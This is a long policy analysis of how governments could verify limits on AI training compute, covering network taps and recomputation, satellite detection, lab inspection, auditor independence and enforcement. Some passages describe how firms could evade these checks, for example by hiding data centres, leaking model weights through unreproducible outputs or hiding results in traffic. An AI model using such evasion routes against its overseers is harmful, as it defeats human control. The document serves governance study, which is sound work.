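The largest providers have their own interests in AI development. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. An investor would lose money if a breach forced the developer to stop a training run. A provider could also lose a very large customer. Google also competes with Anthropic, which gives Google a reason to report a breach but gives Anthropic a reason to keep Google away from its code.

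A law could reduce these conflicts by making providers file their usage records routinely, so that no one at the provider has to decide whether to report a customer. The law would help much less with developers that own their data centres. Google, for example, trains its models mostly on its own machines, so no outside company has a bill to compare with Google's report.

### How small a data centre outsiders can find

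Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. They base this on a test in which a classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample above that size and missed every smaller one.

Larger sites are easier to identify from outside, largely because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 fits inside a shipping container and has no distinctive external features.

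Electricity records have a similar limit, and the verifier needs the utility's help to get them. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. A data centre drawing 100 kilowatts would also be hard to pick out among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

By the earlier arithmetic, 10,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month. A site built for such a run is about the smallest that satellites can reliably find. A site with 1,000 chips would probably escape notice but would need nearly ten months for the same run. Under the limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, those 1,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in a month. Stricter caps are therefore harder to check from outside, and governments will face pressure to tighten caps as algorithms improve.

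Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state deliberately hides its chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as thresholds fall. They caution that their 10,000-chip limit rests on one public study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

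A private company would have more trouble hiding a data centre from its own government than a state would have hiding one from other states, because the company needs a landlord, a power supplier and staff, any of whom might reveal it. Domestic regulators should probably worry more about hidden work in the data centres they already know about than about secret ones.

### From network tap to verdict

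According to Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, enforcement of compute thresholds rests on self-reporting because there is no technical means of verifying training. Several groups are trying to develop one. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a complete system for two rival states. Applied to a firm and its verifier, it would work as follows:

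1. Network taps, which are small devices on the data cables, copy everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers.
2. The tap computes a hash of each batch of traffic and sends the verifier only the hash. A hash is a short string calculated from data. Anyone who has the data can calculate it again and compare, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.
3. The firm stores the data and writes a manifest, which lists the job that each stretch of traffic belongs to.
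4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The firm must enter the matching data into a sealed group of computers inside its own building.
5. Those computers calculate the hashes again, rerun the job, and compare the result with the recorded output. They also check whether the job obeyed the rules.
6. Only a short verdict leaves the sealed computers, and both sides can see it.

The hashes in the second step are cryptographic commitments. Once the verifier has them, the firm can't change its records without creating a mismatch. The firm also has to submit the hashes before it knows which records the verifier will choose.

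Rival states are unlikely to trust the same computer to check compute use, because neither can rule out tampering with its chips. Cankaya would have each of two states supply a computer and a third party supply another. All three would receive the same data, and the system would give a verdict only if their results matched. Fast commercial chips could do the heavy recomputation without being trusted. They would receive a job's inputs but not its claimed output, so a rigged chip couldn't copy that output to fake a match. A national regulator could perhaps use simpler equipment, since it can inspect the firm's premises and punish tampering directly.

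A mismatch does not prove that the firm lied, because a hardware fault can cause one too. If one honest record in 10,000 failed to reproduce, 300 checks a day would produce about 11 false alarms a year, and false alarms make an agreement harder to sustain. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations to determine whether a mismatch came from error or malice. A firm that can't produce the data behind a hash fails the check.

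Recomputation can establish what a job did, but someone still has to judge its purpose. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors could help, and cites one that classified jobs as training or inference from data such as power use and temperature. That inspector was built on Anthropic's model, Claude, so a verifier that used it to inspect Anthropic would depend on the firm in another way.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a firm show that a statement about its data is true without revealing the data, might eventually remove the need for the sealed computers. But they are still slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass of a mid-sized language model over about 2,000 tokens. Without the proof, the chip could do the same pass in under a second. This delay may be tolerable if the verifier needs only a few hundred proofs.

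### What random checks can find

If a fraction *p* of records is false, the chance that *n* random checks include at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same formula as for Dean and Larsen's sample of 30 projects. Cankaya gives these values, assuming that a check always recognises a false record:

| Random checks | Chance of a hit if 1% of records are false | Chance of a hit if 0.1% are false |
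|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

If 1% of a firm's records are false, a verifier needs about 300 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the firm has 10,000 chips or a million. If false records are ten times rarer, the verifier needs about ten times as many checks.

Checks on individual jobs can catch a forbidden run that would go unnoticed in the percentages of a compute report. In the earlier example of a firm with a million chips, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes up about 2.1% of the firm's compute over two weeks. Suppose the firm records the run as customer service and each record covers an equal amount of compute. Then 300 checks have a 99.8% chance of including part of the run. If the firm spreads the run over twelve weeks and faces 300 checks every two weeks, the chance of including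 part of it is 65% in each round and 99.8% over all six rounds.

When 1% of records are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one if they recognise every false record they examine, but only a 63% chance if they recognise one in three. Checks could easily be that unreliable when the question is whether a "safety" experiment was really capabilities research.

Checking records cannot reveal a workload that was never recorded. If a firm trains a model in a data centre without taps, the verifier could recompute every record from the firm's other data centres, find them all true, and still not learn about the model. Random checks are therefore limited by how well the verifier can find undeclared chips and how completely the taps cover the known ones.

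### Traffic that no declared job explains

A firm might also run a job inside a tapped data centre without declaring it in the manifest. The taps would still record anything the job sent out. Cankaya would therefore require that the verifier be able to reproduce nearly all outgoing traffic from the recorded inputs and declared jobs. The firm could still run a secret job, but it would have trouble getting the results out.

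*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would carry all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway would hash the contents and remove places where the firm could hide extra information, such as unused fields in the addressing data. The researchers acknowledge that it wouldn't directly prevent undeclared work.

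This restriction seems better suited to caps on training runs than to caps on research. A trained model is a very large file, so it is hard to get out unnoticed, but the useful result of an experiment may be one sentence about which method worked better. Cankaya and colleagues say that trying to block all hidden communication is probably futile, and that the verifier must also account for how the chips spend their time.

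The largest remaining gap is in the outputs of AI models, which a verifier can't yet always reproduce exactly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a very large cluster could leak an entire model through this gap within days. They think exact recomputation could close most of it. They leave open how much of a data centre's other traffic a verifier could explain, since much of it has nothing to do with AI workloads.

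*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers stronger measures. One is to make a firm prove that declared work accounts for over 95% of its computation, leaving no more than 5% for secretly generating practice attempts to train a model. Another is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, before the firm can finish copying a newly trained version to the machines that would run it. The post estimates that measures like these could probably gain at least a year if governments introduced them early enough.

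Verifiers could also limit the volume of traffic without reading any of it. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than serving one, so a cap on traffic between groups of chips could make large training runs impractical while letting the firm serve customers. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* explains that such limits use only the amount and rate of communication, whereas taps typically collect its content. The limits would therefore expose less than taps, but they couldn't show what a permitted job was for.

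### Six layers and how ready they are

Network taps are one of six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose. The other two technical layers are security features built into AI chips, which could log what the chips do, and sensors outside the chips that measure things like power use. The remaining three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. If fully developed, each layer could verify compliance by itself, and using them together would compensate for failures in any one.

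Using several layers of verification could make evasion much harder. If three layers each missed a breach half the time and their failures were independent, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But some failures are probably linked. Interviews and whistleblower programmes rely on many of the same employees, so a firm can weaken both by limiting a project to a few loyal people. Power sensors and network taps may both miss a site that the verifier doesn't know about.

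Baker and colleagues say that a firm or state could likely get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. For example, sensors are useful only if the verifier can predict how much power the declared jobs should have used, and they list making that prediction as an open problem. They think the personnel-based layers could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, though it is unclear how much assurance.

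Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. New security features in chips would take years to reach enough of the world's chips. Devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install, although the difficulty, cost and time of using them at scale are uncertain.

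Engineers have since made some progress on individual parts. MIRI reports that two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, prototyped network taps in 2025 and 2026. Cankaya and colleagues had not yet tested the full design of their gateway, but they estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts.

The taps themselves should be cheap. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, by Cankaya, estimates that taps at a data centre's boundary would have an upfront cost of less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data centre. Taps on the much heavier traffic inside it would be harder to build. For the whole system, including recomputation, Cankaya sets a target of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

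All of these designs need the firm's cooperation or a legal power to compel it. Someone has to install the devices, inspect the building, and make sure no other cables or transmitters connect the servers to the outside world. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters or leaves. The firm also has to store the data behind the hashes for as long as the verifier may ask for that data. The firm could refuse any of this, but it would have to refuse openly, which is harder to excuse than leaving something out of a report.

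### Inspectors in place of new devices

Governments may not need to wait for this technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to internal messages, code and computing logs, and could question employees and examine the hardware.

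The argument is that developers already log their experiments and computing jobs, and many record what employees do on their screens. An inspector could start with the jobs that use the most compute and ask what each was for. This would help answer a question that recomputation leaves open, whether a project is capabilities research under another name, because the inspector could read the project's plans and talk to its engineers.

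The access would be much broader than what embedded evaluators have now, and governments would guarantee it. But most of the evidence would still come from the firm's own systems. A team that kept its work out of logs and internal messages might escape notice, though it would have to do so with inspectors in the building. Inspectors would also need AI to read so much material, and AI Frontiers suggests they might use the firm's own agents. Agents from elsewhere would be safer, since the firm could influence what its own agents flag.

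Researchers disagree about how far verification can rely on inspectors. AI Frontiers considers them sufficient for robust verification, and points out that American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads by hand. Harack and colleagues think personnel-based methods are less suitable as the sole basis for an agreement, because they raise security problems and may be unreliable, but could be useful alongside technical methods. The comparison with nuclear inspections may be too favourable, because a warhead is easier to recognise than a forbidden experiment.

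Whole-lab inspection doesn't find hidden data centres either. AI Frontiers proposes looking for them with chip sales records, satellite images and electricity data, and expresses confidence that these would be enough. That confidence seems reasonable for newly made chips, but less so for the million or so existing chips that may have no traceable owner.

### The secrets that inspection exposes

In early 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided reassurance, but also opportunities for spying. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. The War on the Rocks essay uses this history to introduce a trade-off described by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman.

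Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare partly because the access needed to verify that a state is complying can also reveal weaknesses that its rival could exploit. The problem is worst when the rival can't learn enough from a distance and has to enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side. Missile silos are relatively easy to observe from outside. But a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to go inside to check it, and may learn valuable things about the rest of the factory.

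An AI data centre's size, power use and supply chain make it visible, but the same chips may serve customers, train models and run workloads for intelligence agencies. The War on the Rocks essay warns that an inspector who measures how the chips are used could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. Better AI makes it harder to verify use without exposing secrets, because it can extract more from the same records, including records collected years earlier.

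The essay proposes a standard called "filterability", under which an inspected party should be able to separate proof of compliance from its secrets, and to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Systems that release only hashes and short verdicts are an attempt to meet this standard. According to the essay, it is conjecture whether any system could meet the standard against a determined state.

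AI Frontiers accepts that admitting inspectors would expose secrets, but argues that countries would lose little, because employees move between companies and states can already steal most of what they want. That will not persuade a government that believes its secrets are still safe, and the leading country has more to lose from sharing its methods. The argument also applies better to commercial secrets than to military work on the same chips.

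A national regulator has an easier version of this problem. A firm may fear leaks to competitors, but its own government is not normally a military rival, and the regulator can punish an inspector who leaks. Domestic rules could therefore rely more on human inspectors while engineers develop the privacy-preserving systems that agreements between rival states may require.

### What still depends on the firm

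Evidence from outside the firm is strongest on how much compute the firm has and weakest on what its research is for. Such evidence could therefore help a lot in enforcing compute thresholds and caps on large training runs, especially once verifiers can recompute individual jobs. A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research would still depend heavily on the firm's explanations, so it would remain the limit most exposed to capture.

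| Method | What it can establish | What still depends on the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' records | How many chips the firm bought | Where the chips are now and what they do |
| Cloud providers' records | How many chips the firm rented, and for how long | The purpose of each job, and all work on chips the firm owns |
| Satellite and electricity data | The location of most large data centres | Disclosure of small or hidden sites, and all information about workloads |
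| Power sensors in the data centre | Roughly how much computing took place | Access for installation, and a description of the jobs |
| Security features in chips | What code and data the chips used, once the technology is secure | Use of chips that have the features, and the purpose of each job |
| Network taps and recomputation | Whether recorded jobs ran as declared | Access, stored data, no unmonitored connections, and the purpose of each job |
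| Whole-lab inspection | What projects were for, and whether staff accounts match the logs | Complete logs, candid staff and continued access |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Breaches that employees know about | How many employees know, and how free they feel to speak |

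## Whether it matters who chooses and pays the verifier

When a finding depends on the firm's account of what its research is for, the verifier has to use judgement, and whoever hires the verifier may be able to influence that judgement. Economists have studied this problem in industries other than AI, where they could compare verifiers' reports with what later proved true. Their studies are the best evidence on whether a verifier's source of income affects what it reports.

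### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain industrial plants to have private auditors check their pollution every year. Each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed this system. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to the reform and left the other 240 under the usual system.

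The reformed plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central fund paid every auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent engineers did back-checks, returning to a random sample of plants to measure the same pollutants again. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how close their readings came to the engineers'.

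Under the old system, auditors reported illegal levels of particulates (soot and dust) at only 7% of plants, while independent measurements found them at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, as you would expect if auditors were making up numbers.

The reform made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. Auditors who worked at both reformed and unreformed plants reported more truthfully at the reformed ones, so the improvement can't have come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

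The reformed plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator was most likely to punish them. More truthful reports therefore changed what the plants did, and verifying a compute limit is likewise meant to change what AI firms do.

### Why the payment can't take all the credit

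Every reformed plant got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. To isolate the effect of central payment, the researchers would have needed a group of plants where only the payer changed. Pay for accuracy started a year after the other reforms, but comparing the two years wouldn't isolate its effect either, because by the second year auditors had also learned that the back-checks were real.

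The back-checks might have caused most of the improvement in accuracy. An auditor who expects an engineer to repeat the measurement has a reason to be accurate even if the plant pays. Central payment without back-checks could have produced careless auditors. A flat fee removes the reason to please the plant, but an auditor can still save time by making up a reading without visiting the plant.

The experiment did not test central payment on its own, so a legislature that copied only that part would be relying on an untested measure. The back-checks are the hardest part to copy for a compute limit. An engineer can repeat a chimney reading with her own probe, and a second compute auditor can likewise recount the chips. But to judge whether a project was safety research, the second auditor would mostly read the same files and talk to the same staff as the first.

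Random assignment would also work differently with so few firms. If five audit bodies took turns at five developers, each developer would know all its possible auditors and could try to stay on good terms with all of them, for example by hiring their staff.

### Bond ratings

The rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done since 1970. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

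When investors paid S&P, it rated bonds lower than Moody's rated the same bonds. After issuers started paying, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The ratings rose only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, either because it could expect higher fees or because the bond's credit quality was low.

This is closer than the Gujarat experiment to a test of payment alone. Using Moody's as a benchmark also rules out causes that would have affected both agencies, such as a change in the economy. But S&P chose when to switch, and other things at the agency may have changed at about the same time. The higher ratings were also not necessarily less accurate, since S&P might have been too strict before.

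A regulator can see whether a bond later defaults. One default proves little, because even a good bond has some chance of failing, but a record of hundreds of bonds can reveal a lenient rating agency. A compute verifier would also make hundreds of judgements in classifying a firm's projects, but no later event like a default would show whether a project was capabilities research. The nearest equivalent would be finding that a method from a "safety" project had improved the firm's next model, and an outsider might never learn of that.

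### Vehicle emissions tests

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Drivers there choose and pay the facility that tests their car, and most want the car to pass. Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

This is a correlation, and garages with many competitors may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. But it fits the simple explanation that garages compete partly by being lenient when customers can easily go elsewhere.

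The regulator could check a garage by promptly retesting a car or by sending in a car with a known fault. A compute verifier could similarly rerun recorded jobs if the firm had stored the necessary data. It would have more trouble planting a fault without the firm's knowledge, because the firm controls its own logs.

### Banks that measure their own risk

In banking, the regulated firms can supply the measurement themselves. From 2007, German banks could, with regulators' approval, use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were, and a lower estimate let a bank hold less capital. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used data on individual loans and found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. An earlier version found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks'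 estimates.

Banks also charged higher interest on loans made under the model-based approach, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than they had told the regulator. The regulator could eventually see the defaults too, but only after the banks had held too little capital for some time.

A developer that uses its own classifier to label its research is in much the same position as these banks. A compute verifier wouldn't see anything as clear as a default, but it could look for indirect evidence like the interest rates. If a firm labels a project as safety research but plans, staffs and budgets for it as part of its next model, those decisions are probably better evidence of the project's purpose than the label.

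### Auditors that the developer hires

In the simplest arrangement for AI, each developer hires its own auditor, as the White House accord allows. OpenAI's proposal for federal policy would also have developers hire their own auditors, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, considers this the weakest separation of developer and tester among the main proposals of mid-2026.

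The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks. To limit the conflict of interest, the bill would bar the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and prohibit payment that depends on the audit's result.

These rules would prevent a bonus for a clean report, but a developer could still replace an auditor whose report it disliked. New York's garages had a reason to pass cars even without a bonus, because a driver whose car failed could go elsewhere next time.

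Hiring the auditor for other work creates a further conflict of interest. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), whose company sells independent assessments, doubts that an assessor can be objective about controls it helped design. A compute auditor who had helped build a firm's workload classifier would have the same problem.

### Licensed verifiers

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to audit AI developers. The idea owes much to *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026). In their model, governments set the outcomes they want, license private regulators, and audit those regulators against the outcomes. Firms must buy regulatory services from one of the licensed regulators. Hadfield and Clark (Clark works at Anthropic) expect competition to make private regulators develop better methods than a government agency would.

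The emissions study suggests that competition can have the opposite effect when the customer wants leniency. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government's audits to prevent this, but those audits require knowing the outcomes. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, objects that the government would have to develop and run its own tests to check whether the private auditors' results were valid, duplicating their work. For compute, some duplication may be worth paying for, since back-checks also duplicate work.

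The FRONTIER Act would apply a version of this model to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Each would have to retain a licensed IVO and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO would have to report at least every six months and describe any material limits on its access.

The IVO would send each report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for a softer version before the government saw it. The public would get a redacted copy. The Under Secretary could also order extra assessments to reproduce or validate earlier findings. If a different IVO did them, these would work like the back-checks in Gujarat.

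The bill's provisions on IVOs don't say when a developer may dismiss one. The Under Secretary's regulations could fill this gap. If they don't, a developer could legally switch from a strict IVO to a lenient one.

An IVO would lose its licence if the models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a reason to report problems. But the bill also protects them from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, so a careless IVO would risk little besides its licence.

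The bill's sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. LegiScan's page on the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no further action by early September. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so its Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, would be in the majority if she reintroduced it.

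### What California enacted

California has enacted two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. Reports on SB 813 conflict. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a bill that would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met a private body's standards, and says it failed. But Senator Jerry McNerney's office announced in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the governor had signed SB 813 and that it takes effect on 1 January.

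The explanation seems to be that legislators rewrote the bill. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has a signing date of 9 September 2026 and contains no such protection. A court may consider an audit as relevant evidence, but the audit doesn't decide the case. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs. An IVO may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses if the fee doesn't depend on the result.

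The governor approved AB 1405 at about the same time. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may conduct the audits the law covers. The state can remove auditors who break the rules. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The official summary of the enacted version mentions only a ban on seeking such a job during the audit, which would do little about an auditor who plans to apply soon afterward.

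### Pooled and public funding

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that developers pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million, close to what large American companies pay for financial audits. Assessors would rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference.

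This is the AI proposal most like the Gujarat reform, but it has no random assignment and no back-checks. Its funding also starts as voluntary contributions, so a developer that disliked the fund's assessors could stop paying. A levy set by law would prevent this. The government could instead fund the work from taxes, but the verifier would then depend on yearly budget decisions by politicians, whom developers can lobby.

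Who chooses and dismisses the verifier probably matters more than who pays it. If developers must pay a fixed levy but have no say in who audits them, they can't use the money to reward leniency. If taxpayers fund the audits but each developer picks its auditor, an auditor still has to please developers to get work. None of the studies above tests this directly, since the Gujarat experiment changed who chose the auditors and who paid them at the same time.

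### Insurance that puts capital at risk

AI Frontiers proposes that governments require developers to buy liability insurance. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but the insurer could lose its own money if it overlooked a serious risk, so it would have a reason to inspect carefully and charge risky developers more.

Thomas doubts that this works for the largest risks. In the United States, private nuclear insurers provide policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a commercial airliner, and the government covers losses above the private tier. If an AI catastrophe caused $100 billion of damage, an insurer with a $500 million policy would pay for half a percent of it. Cyber insurers also struggled for years to judge their customers' risks, because the data were secret and soon out of date.

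A more basic difficulty is that exceeding a compute cap doesn't in itself injure anyone who could make a claim. A liability insurer might even be willing to cover a firm that exceeded the cap carefully.

A government could instead require a compliance bond, under which the insurer pays the fine for a breach and then recovers what it can from the firm. The insurer would investigate the firm before issuing the bond. But an insurer that discovered a breach later would have a reason to stay silent, because it would have to pay only if the government found out. Ordinary liability insurance has less of this problem, because accident damage usually comes to light whether or not the insurer reports the risk. A bond would therefore need a separate reward for reporting, large enough to meet the condition against collusion described earlier.

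### A supervised body of competitors

Thomas proposes that Congress create a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. He suggests giving this role to the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry association. Every developer above a certain size would have to join and pay fees, and each would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. A new federal agency would have the final say on rules and penalties.

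A developer couldn't escape a strict inspector by leaving the body, because membership would be compulsory. Its competitors would understand its work better than most officials do, and would have a reason to want the rules enforced against it. However, the body might have only about a dozen members, and they could agree to be lenient with one another. Thomas acknowledges the risk of capture and wants independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene.

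Under a compute limit, board members from rival companies could not safely see a developer's job logs. The inspectors would have to be permanent staff who kept the details from the board, so the body would lose some of the expertise that justifies letting competitors regulate each other.

The proposals compare as follows. Where a proposal leaves a point open, the table gives the most natural reading.

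| Design | Who selects | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the developer | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer first, then others as the contract or law requires |
| Licensed IVO under the FRONTIER Act | The developer, among licensed IVOs | The developer | The developer, unless regulations forbid it; the government can revoke the licence | The government and developer together; the public gets a redacted copy |
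| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund | The fund | Left open |
| Mandatory insurance | The developer chooses the insurer, which chooses its inspectors | The developer, through premiums | The developer can change insurers | The insurer and the developer |
| Supervised industry body | The body, under agency rules | Member firms, through fees | The body or the agency | The body and the agency |

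### What a compute limit would change

Most of these proposals are for safety audits, in which the auditor judges whether a developer manages its risks adequately. The FRONTIER Act uses compute only to decide which models it covers, namely those trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It doesn't require IVOs to verify how a developer divides its compute.

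Some of the work of verifying a compute limit would be easier to assign and check than a safety audit. Two teams that count the same chips should get the same number, so a regulator could measure auditors' accuracy and base their pay on it, as in Gujarat. It could also rotate auditors often, because counting chips requires little knowledge of a particular firm's research.

Classifying research is different, because frequent rotation would waste what a reviewer had learned about a developer's code. A regulator could let reviewers stay longer and have independent reviewers recheck a sample of their files, as in the test for capture described earlier. This would be a weaker back-check than the one in Gujarat, because the independent reviewers would see only what the developer put in the files.

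### Independent payment and dependent data

Critics can reply that changing who pays the verifier doesn't make it less dependent on the firms' data. A centrally paid auditor who receives a false log will honestly report the wrong figure. The Gujarat auditors could already measure pollution accurately, and the reform gave them a reason to do so. The German banks, by contrast, produced the estimates themselves, so a better-paid supervisor would still have started from the banks' models.

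Paying a verifier independently helps more when the verifier has better evidence. Suppose a verifier hired by the firm reports only half of the breaches it finds, while an independently paid verifier reports all of them. If the verifier has only a 20% chance of finding a breach because the firm controls the records, independent payment raises the chance that the breach is reported from 10% to 20%. If outside measurements increase the chance of finding the breach to 80%, independent payment raises the chance of a report from 40% to 80%, which is four times the gain.

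Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, treat the two problems separately. Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can give. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter. They consider the first level the best of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible.

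Even a fully financially independent auditor might therefore provide only the first level of assurance. The second level could be enough for a compute threshold that firms have little reason to evade. A binding cap gives firms a strong reason to deceive the auditor, so it needs something closer to the fourth level.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, and they call for urgent study of alternatives to having the audited company pay. Some of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the problem well but also stand to gain from more demand for audits.

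The critics' reply is a little too strong, because an auditor's independence can affect what data it gets. An auditor that can't lose the contract is freer to reject an incomplete log, insist on speaking to an engineer, or state publicly that the firm refused. If the law then treats undocumented compute as capabilities research, the firm has a reason to hand over the records. This works only for compute the auditor knows about, because even an independent auditor can't ask for the logs of a cluster it has never heard of.

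## Whether a detected breach would be punished in time

Suppose a firm may use at most 15% of its compute for capabilities research, and an independent auditor finds that it used 20%. The auditor can report the breach but usually has no power to fine the firm or stop its work. Officials have to accept the finding, decide on a response and carry it out, and the firm can benefit from the extra research in the meantime.

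### From a finding to a penalty

Punishing a breach requires detection, attribution (establishing who was responsible), a decision and a sanction. Different people can block the process at each stage.

| Stage | Who must act | On whose evidence | What acting may cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | An auditor, employee or outside observer | Mostly the firm's | A contract or a job |
| Attribution | A regulator, often helped by the firm's own investigators | The firm's logs and staff | Time, and the embarrassment of accusing the wrong party |
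| Decision | Senior officials, and perhaps a court | The auditor's findings and the firm's reply | Lawsuits and political conflict |
| Sanction | Officials, and sometimes the firm's suppliers | Proof that the firm has paid or stopped | Angry customers and lost sales |

Attribution can be quick if the firm cooperates. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before it knew whose AI agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A firm accused of breaching a compute limit might blame a careless team or an agent that started jobs without permission, and the firm's own logs would be the main evidence. A law could avoid a dispute over who was responsible by making the firm liable for every job on its chips, whoever started it.

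The decision to punish a breach may be harder because, as Basu argues, officials will enforce a rule only if it suits them. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned it of severe consequences after the European Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. A Commission official who considers fining an American AI developer has to expect a similar reaction.

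### Available fines and necessary fines

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). For a hypothetical firm with $40 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.2 billion.

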